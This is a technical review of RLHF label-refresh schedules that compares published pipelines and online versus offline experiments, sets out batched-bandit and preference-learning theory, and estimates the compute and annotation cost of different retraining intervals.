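In the table, the intervals in labels for Ziegler, Stiennon and Bai come from arithmetic on the published totals.

| Loop | Year | Between updates | Rounds | Total labels | What the developers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
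| Ziegler and colleagues, GPT-2 summariser | 2019 | At most about 3,200 labels | 20 reward-model fits in one policy run | Up to 60,000 best-of-four choices per run | Reward model afresh on all labels; the policy kept training |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summariser | 2020 | About 5,200 to 31,100 labels; time not disclosed | 4 successive reward models | 64,832 comparisons | Reward model on all labels so far; new policies from supervised models |
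| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 2022 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Rankings for about 33,000 training prompts | Reward model and policy |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic assistant | 2022 | Roughly a week; about 4,400 comparisons | About 5 weekly rounds | About 162,000 comparisons, 22,000 of them from the weekly phase | New reward models and policies on old and new labels |
| *Llama 2*, Meta | 2023 | Label batches weekly; policy interval not disclosed | 14 batches, 5 policy versions | 1,418,091 comparisons | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety; policy |
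| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta | 2024 | Not disclosed | 6 | Not disclosed | Reward model on all comparisons; policy by fine-tuning, then DPO mainly on recent ones |

### What set the pace

These developers collected new labels because of distribution shift, but their reasons for choosing longer intervals were mostly practical. Ziegler and colleagues wanted simpler software and more time to check labels, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted closer contact with labellers. Meta's batches grew as fast as it could add annotators and the annotators could learn the job. These schedules reflect what each team could manage with its people and tools, and another schedule might have produced a better model from the same labels.

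The improvement from one version to the next doesn't show which retraining interval works best either. Between the first and last versions of Llama 2, Meta increased the number of labels, made the prompts harder and added a second training algorithm. Any of these changes could have made the fifth version better, whether the updates came weekly or monthly. To isolate the effect of the interval, a developer would have to run the same project at least twice with equal numbers of labels, and few would want to pay annotators for that. Ziegler and colleagues and Bai and colleagues ran small controlled comparisons, but these compared newer labels with older ones and did not test several intervals.

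Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much changed between updates. Bai and colleagues collected about 4,400 comparisons a week, while Meta was collecting almost 250,000 a week by the end of Llama 2. The distance the policy has moved matters more, and that depends on how hard developers train it in each round. Two teams that both retrain weekly could therefore have very different needs for new labels. Stiennon and colleagues report that their first policy trained with reinforcement learning had a KL divergence of only 1.8 from its supervised starting model, while later ones ranged from 3.8 to 19.

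The published record is probably somewhat biased too, because developers are more likely to publish a project that produced a good model and may never write up a schedule that failed. The account by Ziegler and colleagues is useful partly because they explained what went wrong.

### How far models have replaced fresh human labels

If annotators limit how often developers can retrain, labels from other models could let them retrain more often. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models doing part of the labelling, though in several cases people still make or check some of the judgements. Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data already came from models, and for many prompts the reward model chose the best of 10 to 30 answers, but Meta still asked people for new comparisons in every round.

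ByteDance used both human and automatic judgements for a model that handles images and text, described in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its latest reward models ranked the candidate answers, and annotators used this ranking as a guide. The developers say this made the work faster and the judgements more consistent. Some of that consistency could come from annotators going along with the suggested order, which would pass the reward model's mistakes into the data for its successor. ByteDance also built comparisons without a human judge by having existing models check answers against known correct ones.

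Help from models can make human labels more useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of labelling examples for a reward model. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the initial reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding a language model's notes on the kind of task and what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and letting annotators use search engines and leading language models increased it to 3.2. The three sets of examples already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than that difference.

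New batches of feedback may still contain preferences that models trained on older data can't predict. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on chat models in commercial use. When the developers tested reward models on batches collected after their training data, accuracy was about 55–60% for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but did little for earlier ones. The developers conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Noisy labels could also keep accuracy on unseen batches low, so these figures alone don't show how quickly preferences changed.

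Other projects reuse existing comparisons and have a model judge them again. For *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers had a large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, use written criteria to pick the better response in each comparison from four public collections. They discarded every pair where the model's choice contradicted the existing label, which left about 109,000. This avoids waiting for annotators, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that feedback from a model may carry over that model's biases. The filter probably removes many wrong labels, but also some correct ones that could have exposed the model's mistakes.

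## Does retraining more often get more from the same number of labels?

Policies trained with regular updates have usually beaten policies trained on a single batch of labels, including in one test with human judges. The evidence on how often to update is weaker, because the experiments that vary the schedule tend to change other parts of the training too, and most use simulated annotators.

Researchers use "online" to mean two different things. It can mean that annotators judge the current policy's responses, so the labels stay recent. It can also mean that the policy trains on responses it has just generated, scored by a reward model fitted to old labels. PPO always works in the second way, even when all the human labels are for the starting policy's responses. DPO in its original form does neither, because it trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. When an experiment finds that online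 training works better, the cause may be new labels, new responses or both.

### The same 200,000 labels on different schedules

Asghari and colleagues tested offline, periodic and online schedules with 200,000 simulated labels each, on prompts ranging from coding to summarisation. The labels came from a Gemini-based annotator trained on real human feedback. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

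The schedules differ in how out of date the policy is when the annotator judges its responses. After 100,000 labels under the offline schedule, the annotator is still comparing responses from the starting policy. The periodic schedule updates the policy every 25,600 labels, so its third and latest update came at 76,800 labels, and the annotator has since judged 23,200 pairs from that version. Under the online schedule, the policy is never more than one batch of 64 labels behind.

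Asghari and colleagues report that offline training did much worse than the alternatives, although its win rate against the starting policy rose as labels accumulated. The best method was a version of online training that also chose which responses to compare. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. The ordinary online and periodic schedules came in between. Because the best method changed both the update schedule and the choice of comparisons, the tenfold reduction in labels doesn't measure the effect of frequent updates alone.

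The team's gain from updating every 64 labels instead of every 25,600 is less certain. They write that the advantage over offline training grows as the period shrinks, which would put the online schedule ahead of the periodic one. But they used only one period in their experiments and did not quantify the gap between these two schedules. They cite Bai and colleagues as evidence that periodic updates help, but that team retrained weekly and did not test other intervals.

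The online runs also trained the policy on different responses. In offline and periodic training, the policy wrote two random responses to each prompt and the reward model compared them. In online training, it wrote sixteen, and the update used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as well as the pair the annotator had judged. The policy then wrote sixteen responses to each of another 64 prompts and learned from the two best and two worst, without new labels. Two responses far apart in quality give a clearer signal than two random ones, so the online policy may have learned more from each label even if its reward model was no better.

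Asghari and colleagues tuned the settings for each schedule separately by trial and error. This is a reasonable way to find out what each schedule can achieve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining interval. They were fairly generous to offline training, though, saving its policy every 160 steps and keeping the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, so its low score is not simply the result of training past the peak.

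The same simulated annotator supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so any quirk in its preferences counted as quality. Online training may be better at finding such quirks, because the annotator keeps labelling the current policy's outputs. Human annotators have quirks too (labellers in 2019 rewarded copied sentences), but a separate group of judges could at least detect them.

Frequent updates were also less effective without a reward model. The team tried methods that trained the policy directly on the annotator's choices, and the best of them did somewhat better than offline training but worse than online training with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model can score responses no annotator has seen, so each label influences more of the policy's training.

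### Why frequent updates made policies collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a number of batches and then get much worse. Developers can go back to a policy saved before the decline, or lower the learning rate, which makes each update smaller and delays the decline. Asghari and colleagues tried both remedies and got worse policies than with their own method, which changes the training signal.

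For each response $Y$ in a pair, the signal depends on $p$, the reward model's estimate of the probability that the annotator would prefer $Y$ to the other response:

$$s = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Training makes a response more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. The signal is $p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that the team calls an "affirmative nudge".

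Suppose the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%. Without the constant, their signals are +0.10 and −0.10, which cancel out. With a constant of, say, 0.01, they become +0.11 and −0.09. If the two responses are equally good, both signals are zero without the constant, and adding it makes both responses slightly more likely. With this change, the policy no longer collapsed, and the team did not have to lower the learning rate.

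Asghari and colleagues do not say what causes the collapse, so any explanation of why the nudge works is partly conjecture. When training makes a bad response less likely, other responses must become more likely, and some of these may be strange text that no one has judged. During training, the policy picks each token from its five most likely candidates. Less likely tokens never appear in a comparison, so the reward model cannot correct a gradual rise in their probability. The nudge makes the sampled responses a little more likely, which would reduce the probability of this unjudged text.

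The KL penalty might not prevent such a drift, because its reference model in these runs was a running average of the policy's recent parameters. The penalty slowed the policy's movement but didn't limit how far it could eventually move. Even small errors could add up over more than 3,000 updates.

The collapse also makes older comparisons of schedules harder to interpret. Without the nudge, an online run could finish above or below a periodic one depending on when the developers stopped it. A poor result for online training may therefore reflect an unstable algorithm and be weak evidence about the value of recent labels.

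### Human labels collected before or during training

Ziegler and colleagues had people supply the labels and judge the results. Their online and offline versions used the same number of labels and both trained the policy with PPO. The main difference was that labellers saw responses from the changing policy in the online version, but only from the original model in the offline version.

The timing of the labels made almost no difference when the model continued stories. With 5,000 labels each, the two versions tied at 50% for cheerful continuations, and the online version won 52% of comparisons for vividly descriptive ones. The online version did better on summaries. With 60,000 labels each, it won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts without explaining the discrepancy.

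A lead of this size is far too large to come from the choice of articles, because each contest used 1,024 articles and three labellers judged each one. However, the training runs varied a lot, and repeating them with human labels was expensive. Other contests suggest how large this variation was. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels beat one with 15,000 labels 79% of the time, but beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. On news, it beat the model with 15,000 labels 47% of the time and the one with 30,000 62% of the time.

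Extra labels shouldn't make a summariser worse, so these reversals probably come from chance differences between runs. If chance may have produced a 60–40 result in the wrong direction, the 64–36 result in the expected direction is weaker evidence. The online version won by a similar margin on both kinds of text, which makes pure chance less likely, but two pairs of runs are still very few.

Automatic scores are inconclusive. On news, the online version averaged 28.7 on ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, compared with 25.6 for the offline version. On Reddit posts, the online version scored 11.2 and the offline version 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues say the gap on news may be largely noise. But when they read the summaries, they found that the offline model's were often inaccurate, which is some evidence of a real difference in quality.

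They suggest that timing mattered less in the story tasks because those tasks needed so little data. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well. If 5,000 labels already contain nearly everything the policy can use, collecting labels later in training adds little. They also adjusted the KL penalty in these tasks to keep the policy at a set distance from the original model, which would have helped keep the old labels relevant.

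These results are evidence that some updating is better than none on a harder task, but we can't tell from them whether updating every 10,000 labels would have worked as well as the online version's more frequent updates.

### Two and three rounds of critiques

Scheurer and colleagues ran a small multi-round test of learning from written critiques, separate from their single-round main experiment. People wrote the critiques and judged the final summaries of 698 test posts. Every comparison was between models trained on the same number of rewritten summaries, each based on one critique.

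The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 rewrites from the first round. The resulting policy summarised another 100 Reddit posts, annotators criticised those summaries, and text-davinci-001 rewrote them. The team then continued training the policy on the new rewrites. For comparison, they also continued training the first-round policy on 100 more first-round rewrites, for the same posts as the new ones. The critiques behind those rewrites addressed summaries by text-davinci-001, which had written all the first-round summaries.

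The two-round policy won 53.2% of the contests, with a standard error of 1.9 points. A lead this small could easily arise by chance.

Scheurer and colleagues tested two ways of using the later rounds. One continued training the same policy each round, and the other pooled the rewrites from every round and trained GPT-3 from scratch. They also compared these multi-round policies with GPT-3 trained from scratch on 200 or 300 first-round rewrites, because a developer with 200 first-round rewrites would normally train on all of them together.

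| Policy trained on several rounds | Opponent, trained on first-round data only | Win rate, 200 rewrites | Win rate, 300 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from round to round | Continued from its first 100 rewrites | 53.2% | Not tested |
| Continued from round to round | Trained from scratch | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Trained from scratch on pooled rounds | Trained from scratch | 48.9% | 55.6% |

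Every win rate in the table has a standard error of 1.9 points. Only the 55.6% is clearly different from 50%, at almost three standard errors above it. That is fairly strong evidence that this particular policy wins more than half the time, but the standard error covers only variation among the test summaries and judgements, so another training run could come out differently.

Scheurer and colleagues suspect that continued training causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns from new examples. The third-round rewrites might be better training data, but a policy that learns from them alone could lose some of what it gained in the first two rounds. Training from scratch on all the rewrites avoids this. The hypothesis fits the results with 300 rewrites, where pooling won and continued training tied, and what Wolf and colleagues found when they restarted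 the policy in each round.

If the second round produced better data and pooling prevented forgetting, the pooled policy should have won with 200 rewrites too, but it scored 48.9%. Scheurer and colleagues say they don't know why. They add that training settings could account for some of the differences, because they tuned them separately for the policies trained from scratch on 200 and 300 rewrites, while continued training kept the settings used for 100 rewrites.

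The later rounds may also have started from worse summaries than the first. In the main experiment, GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 rewrites won 19.6% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while text-davinci-001 won 22.5%. So although the second-round critiques addressed the current policy's mistakes, that policy was probably no better than the model criticised in the first round. Later critiques might have added more if the first-round policy had been stronger.

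The pooled policies also did not follow the full procedure, in which each policy writes the summaries for the next round. The third-round summaries came from the policy with continued training, not the one trained from scratch on pooled data. Scheurer and colleagues planned to test the full procedure next. Until someone tests it with more critiques, these results give only weak support for repeated rounds.

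### New responses judged with old labels

Some of the benefit of online training does not require new labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). In place of human annotators, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel existing pairs of responses from four public datasets. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from these pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. This smaller model then judged new pairs that the policy wrote as it trained.

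Both policies used the same loss function, a relative of DPO, and learned about the simulated annotator's preferences only from the same labels. In a standard run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, the online policy learned from 128,000 pairs that the annotator had never labeled. The same simulated annotator then judged the results by comparing each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed opponent.

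Online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, and the gaps were clearest on summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline policies but used one fixed set for the online runs, which gave the offline policies an advantage.

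They then tested several explanations, one being that the online policy might do better simply because it sees more varied responses. To check this, they saved all the pairs from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling them keeps the same responses and judgements, but the policy may see a pair from step 3,900 at the start and one from step 50 near the end.

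Shuffling removed most of the advantage. On three of the datasets, the offline policy did little better with the shuffled pairs than with the original ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it came much closer to the online result. So on most datasets, the policy needed to train on responses like its own at the right time, and the overall variety of responses was not enough.

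However, as Tang and colleagues increased the amount of shuffling, performance stayed level at first and then fell sharply. This suggests that the policy can learn from slightly outdated responses without much loss, which would favour updating in batches over updating after every few labels. But the experiment varied the point in training at which the policy saw pairs that a fixed preference model had already judged, so it didn't test how long developers can wait before collecting new human labels.

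Poor responses in the original datasets might also have limited the offline policy. To test this, Tang and colleagues had fully trained online policies write new pairs of responses, which the simulated annotator labelled. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and still had a low win rate, even though much better policies had written the responses. Data close to what the starting policy would write worked better. A developer therefore can't replace regular updates with excellent responses from a much stronger model.

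The smaller preference model predicted which response the annotator would prefer better than the offline policy did, but this did not explain the gap between online and offline training either. A policy can be used as a classifier by checking which of two responses training has made relatively more likely. By this measure, offline policies were 60–70% accurate on the original pairs and online policies were about 50% accurate or worse, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy was only weakly related to win rate. The gap also persisted with a different type of loss function and with larger policies.

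In all these runs, the preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely as training went on, most clearly in the offline runs. The loss rewards a policy for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, even if both become less likely. The drop is at least consistent with the idea that online policies collapse when probability moves to text outside the comparisons, although Tang and colleagues did not study the nudge.

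*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO can reach the best policy only if the dataset covers the possible responses broadly, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. This theoretical explanation probably does not conflict with the shuffling test, in which the shuffled pairs had the same coverage as the online run but gave worse results on most datasets. Those pairs included only responses from a single series of policies, so they probably did not have the broad coverage that offline methods need. The theorem also concerns which policy a method can eventually reach, while Tang and colleagues measured what happened in a limited number of steps.

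New responses can't make up for old labels indefinitely. Online sampling got more out of the existing labels, but it also moved the policy towards responses that those labels did not cover. Tang and colleagues found that the smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original pairs.

### Rounds with a reward model as annotator

Open-source developers often add rounds by having a reward model label new responses. In *LIONs* (2024), researchers trained a policy with DPO on 10,000 offline pairs, then on 10,000 new pairs in a single online round. The policy performed about as well as one trained on 100,000 offline pairs, so it appears to have needed only a fifth as many pairs.

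The offline policy gained little from its extra data, though. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 offline pairs raised its score on Arena-Hard, an automatic chat benchmark, from 12.7 to 14.9, so the online round had only 2.2 points to make up. The researchers warn that the result may depend on the reward model. The count of 20,000 pairs excludes the data needed to train that model.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 20,000 new prompts in each round. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. They cite the policies of Bai and colleagues to show how far a policy can move away from offline data. A typical response from those policies was over 70 billion times more probable than under the starting policy (a rise of more than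 25 in natural log probability).

The final model did better than an offline DPO baseline on three chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses and the score corrects for length, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 10.2, offline DPO 22.5 and the three-round version 31.3. Dong and colleagues report these scores only for the final model, so it's unclear which round brought the improvement. They also don't state how many pairs the offline baseline used, so the comparison can't show that the rounds got more from an equal number of labels.

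The choice of reward model could matter more than the extra rounds. When Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure with UltraRM-13B as the reward model, the final model scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below their offline baseline. UltraRM-13B favored long responses more strongly, and the policy's answers became longer. If an annotator has a consistent bias, having it label newer responses will not remove the bias and may strengthen its effect.

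### Where the results agree and conflict

| Experiment | What differed | Equal label counts? | Who judged the final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | No refresh, refresh every 25,600 labels, or every 64 | Yes | Simulated annotator | Both kinds of refresh beat none |
| Ziegler and colleagues, stories | Labels on the original model only, or throughout training | Yes, 5,000 | People | About even |
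| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Same | Yes, 60,000 | People | Online won 64–65% |
| Scheurer and colleagues | One, two or three rounds of critiques | Yes, 200 or 300 | People | One clear win in five contests |
| Tang and colleagues | Fixed responses or newly written ones | Yes, with no new labels | Simulated annotator | Online better on four datasets |
| *LIONs* | 10,000 offline plus 10,000 online pairs, or 100,000 offline | No | Automatic benchmarks | About even |
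| Dong and colleagues | Three rounds or offline DPO | Not stated | Automatic benchmarks | Three rounds better |

Online training sometimes only tied in both sets of experiments with human judges, while it won more consistently in those with simulated annotators. Simulations could exaggerate the benefit, since a fixed annotator gives the policy a stable target. But the human experiments were much smaller or used easier tasks, so ties on 5,000 story labels and 300 critiques are consistent with a large gain over 200,000 labels on varied prompts.

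The offline baselines differ too. Asghari and colleagues let their offline policy learn from its own new responses, scored by a fixed reward model. In terms of label timing, this is what Tang and colleagues call online training. Asghari and colleagues therefore measured a gain beyond what new responses already provide, while Tang and colleagues measured the benefit of the new responses themselves. A developer who moves from ordinary DPO to regular rounds of human feedback might get both benefits, but one who already uses PPO should expect only the gain that Asghari and colleagues found.

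The results also conflict on whether each round should continue training the previous round's policy or start again. Scheurer and colleagues got their best result by starting again, as did Wolf and colleagues. Dong and colleagues continued from the latest policy and saw no drop in performance, while saving about half the training time. Asghari and colleagues also kept adjusting one policy throughout their online runs. Dong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference for their KL penalty, which may have protected the policy from drifting or forgetting, whereas Scheurer and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning without such a penalty. Continued training may therefore work well when something such as a KL penalty keeps the policy stable, so its failure under one algorithm is weak evidence against retraining often.

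With a fixed number of labels, the evidence is stronger for going from no refreshes to a few than for going from a few to thousands of tiny updates. A few refreshes helped in tests with human judges on summaries and with a simulated annotator on a wide range of prompts. The evidence for thousands of updates comes mainly from Asghari and colleagues, who changed the training method as well as the interval. Tang and colleagues found that training tolerates mild shuffling, which gives some reason to expect that moderately large batches lose little, provided that developers don't change the policy too much between batches.

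## How many rounds are worth their cost?

A few refreshes of the policy seem to bring much of the benefit, but "a few" could mean two or twenty. The best number depends on how quickly the gains shrink from round to round and on how much a round costs compared with a label. Mathematicians have mostly studied how quickly the gains shrink, in settings much simpler than a language model, and they measure labels or mistakes rather than money.

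### What a few updates can achieve in theory

Clinical trials pose a similar problem, because doctors treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to guide the treatment of the next. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied trials with two treatments and $T$ patients divided into $M$ groups. Their policies give both treatments equally often and test after each group whether one is clearly better. If it is, all remaining patients receive it. If neither is clearly better before the last group, that group gets the treatment with the higher average outcome so far.

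They measure regret, the total benefit lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start. With well-chosen group sizes, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is of order

$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

A trial that updates after every patient has a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The table applies both formulas to 200,000 patients.

| Groups | Exponent of $T$ | Regret, without constants |
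|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 3,420 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 670 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 545 |
| One per patient | 1/2 | 447 |

Going from two groups to three removes more than two-thirds of the regret, while going from five groups to 200,000 removes less than a fifth. The number of groups needed to match $\sqrt{T}$ grows only with $\log \log T$, which is about 2.5 here.

That guarantee is for the worst case, where the treatments are hard to tell apart. If one treatment is much better, a patient-by-patient trial can identify it quickly, and its regret is far less than $\sqrt{T}$. Matching that regret with a grouped trial takes more groups. Another of Perchet and colleagues' policies has regret about $(T/\log T)^{1/M}$ times the best achievable. For 200,000 patients, that factor is about 7 with five groups and 2.6 with ten.

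*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends these results to $K$ treatments and shows that about $\log \log T$ groups are still enough for the worst-case guarantee and about $\log T$ for the other. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) adds linear problems, in which the treatments share features, and adversarial problems, in which rewards need not follow a fixed distribution.

For a language model, each possible response would be a treatment, and there are far more possible responses than labels. The worst-case regret with $K$ options and $T$ patients is about $\sqrt{KT}$, which exceeds $T$ when there are more options than patients, so the guarantee is useless here. Perchet and colleagues also assume that each treatment's results always come from the same distribution, but annotators' standards can change. Regret also counts every patient who got the worse treatment, while a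 developer who pays people to read bad responses cares mostly about the final policy. The pattern of rapidly shrinking gains may still carry over. It also appears in Gao and colleagues' formula and in the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran.

### Theory for preference learning in rounds

Xiong and colleagues analysed a setting closer to practice, with $T$ rounds of $m$ comparisons each. At the start of each round, the developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the best policy for it under a KL penalty. That policy writes one response in each pair, and a second policy, chosen for how informative its responses would be, writes the other.

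They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Their theorem sets the number of rounds at the smallest $n$ (apart from the trivial $n=1$) for which $n \ge d \log n$. The size of each round is

$$m = \frac{d}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights. With high probability, at least one of the resulting policies then comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one, and the developer picks it out with a validation set. With 10 features, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a reward scale from 0 to 1, this means 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons, or 930,000 in all, again without constants. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes each round four times as large but leaves the number of rounds at 36. So in this theory, the number of rounds depends on how complicated people's preferences are, and higher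 accuracy requires larger rounds.

The formula is not practical for choosing the number of rounds for a real reward model. With 4,000 features, it gives about 43,000 rounds. The theorem only shows that this many are enough, and far fewer might work if preferences depend on a small number of features. The linear assumption also requires the features to be fixed, but a neural reward model learns them during training.

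Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, use rounds because updating a large language model after every comparison would cost too much. They drop the Bradley-Terry model and so allow circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The aim becomes a policy that no rival beats by more than $\varepsilon$, once the KL penalty is taken into account. The number of rounds must be at least twice the eluder coefficient, a measure of how much new comparisons can still surprise a model that fits the old ones. Each round then needs

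$$m = \frac{18\,T \log(2T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidate preference functions and $\delta$ the accepted risk of failure. Ten rounds, a million candidates, a 5% risk and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give about 357,000 comparisons a round, more than the largest weekly batch for Llama 2. In their own experiment, Ye and colleagues ran three rounds with a simulated annotator, which were enough to beat offline training.

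The best theoretical case for very few rounds comes from Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their method has two stages. The developer collects labels on the reference policy's responses, trains an intermediate policy, and collects the remaining labels on that policy's responses. The number of labels needed is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right) \log \mathcal{N}$$

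where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, $\mathcal{N}$ counts the reward functions that differ noticeably from one another, and $D$ measures how well the reference policy's responses cover all possible responses. Earlier analyses gave $1/\varepsilon^2$ where this one has $1/\varepsilon$, so at high accuracy the penalty saves a great many labels. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound: when $\varepsilon$ is small, some problems require on the order of $\log \mathcal{N}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels whatever the method. If the reference policy covers the responses well, a third round or a thousandth can therefore improve the worst case only by a constant factor.

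Good coverage is the assumption most likely to fail. $D^2$ is the ratio of the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions, on any response, to their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. If two functions disagree only about a kind of response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, $D^2$ is at least 10,000. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bound is at least a million times $\log \mathcal{N}$ labels. With the much weaker penalty of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, it is at least ten billion times $\log \mathcal{N}$.

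Language models can differ greatly in which responses they are likely to write. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. They concluded that the coverage coefficient in their offline analysis probably "explodes in realistic scenarios". Two stages may well be enough for a policy that stays close to its starting point, but one that moves far from it probably needs intermediate rounds to collect labels on the responses it comes to write.

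These analyses of preference learning make two other assumptions that don't hold in real training. The first is that the true preferences are among the candidates, which a reward model of limited size can't guarantee, as Ackermann and colleagues explain. The second is that the developer can compute the exact best policy for any reward model. PPO only approximates that policy, and in Wolf and colleagues' runs it was still exploiting errors in the reward model after four rounds.

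### A formula for the total cost

The theory treats an update as free. A developer's bill looks more like this:

$$C = cN + FR + pL$$

The developer buys $N$ labels at $c$ each and runs $R$ rounds with a fixed cost of $F$ each. The retraining runs process $L$ labels in total, at a computing cost of $p$ per label. $L$ counts a label once for each run that uses it.

$L$ depends heavily on the schedule. If 200,000 labels arrive in nine equal rounds of about 22,200, retraining from scratch after each round processes $N(R+1)/2$, or 1,000,000, labels. If the developer instead retrains each time the total doubles, from 1,000 labels to 128,000, and once more at 200,000, the nine runs process only 455,000 labels. Adjusting the existing model with each new label processes 200,000.

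To estimate the computing cost per label, suppose the reward model has 70 billion parameters and each comparison contains 2,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or $8.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per comparison. A rented chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 2.1 seconds, which costs 0.175 cents at 3 dollars an hour.

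| Schedule for 200,000 labels | Training runs or updates | Labels processed | Computing cost (dollars) | Longest interval (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine equal rounds, from scratch | 9 | 1,000,000 | 1,750 | about 22,200 |
| Doubling totals, from scratch | 9 | 455,000 | 800 | 72,000 |
| Every 64 labels, incremental | 3,125 | 200,000 | 350 | 64 |
| Every 64 labels, from scratch | 3,125 | 312,600,000 | 547,000 | 64 |

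Retraining the reward model from scratch is very expensive at very short intervals but adds little to the cost at long ones. Doubling the dataset between retrainings saves less than 1,000 dollars compared with adding equal amounts of data, so the choice should depend on how useful the labels are under each schedule. In Bai and colleagues' fit, each doubling of the data added about the same amount of reward-model accuracy, which favours the doubling schedule. But its first run would have only 1,000 comparisons, too few for a reward model to do much better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and its last 72,000 labels would all be for outputs from the same version of the policy. A developer could start with 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons and add an extra update during the final stretch.

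The cost of policy training belongs in $F$ rather than $pL$, because a reinforcement-learning run costs about the same whether the reward model was trained on 20,000 comparisons or 200,000. A developer who restarts the policy each round pays for the whole run again.

### What a label costs

In Scheurer and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries, annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. These averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes.

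| Task | Time for one | Hours for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61.5 s | about 3,400 |
| Critique | 182.5 s | about 10,100 |
| Ideal summary | 195.5 s | about 10,900 |

A critique takes about as long as three comparisons, so it's worth collecting only if it improves the policy as much as three comparisons would. Writing a critique takes nearly as long as writing a summary, but the researchers limited summaries to 48 tokens. For a long answer, writing an ideal version would probably take much longer than criticising a poor one.

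Data collection and human evaluation together cost Scheurer and colleagues $40,000. If annotators did all three tasks for each of the 6,398 posts in the dataset, they worked about 780 hours, which implies roughly $51 an hour, including any share the annotation company kept. At that rate, a comparison would cost about 87 cents, and 200,000 comparisons would cost about $175,000. The real price was probably lower, since the $40,000 also paid for the evaluations.

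Conversations and specialist work cost more. In 2024, Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more on preference data. If Meta bought about as many comparisons as it reported for Llama 2, that would be 7 to 14 dollars each. This rough estimate suggests that label prices can differ tenfold or more between projects.

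Published prices are rare. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he writes, no developer of an open model has released fully open human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. He also says that vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, so later labels may cost more than those in a pilot.

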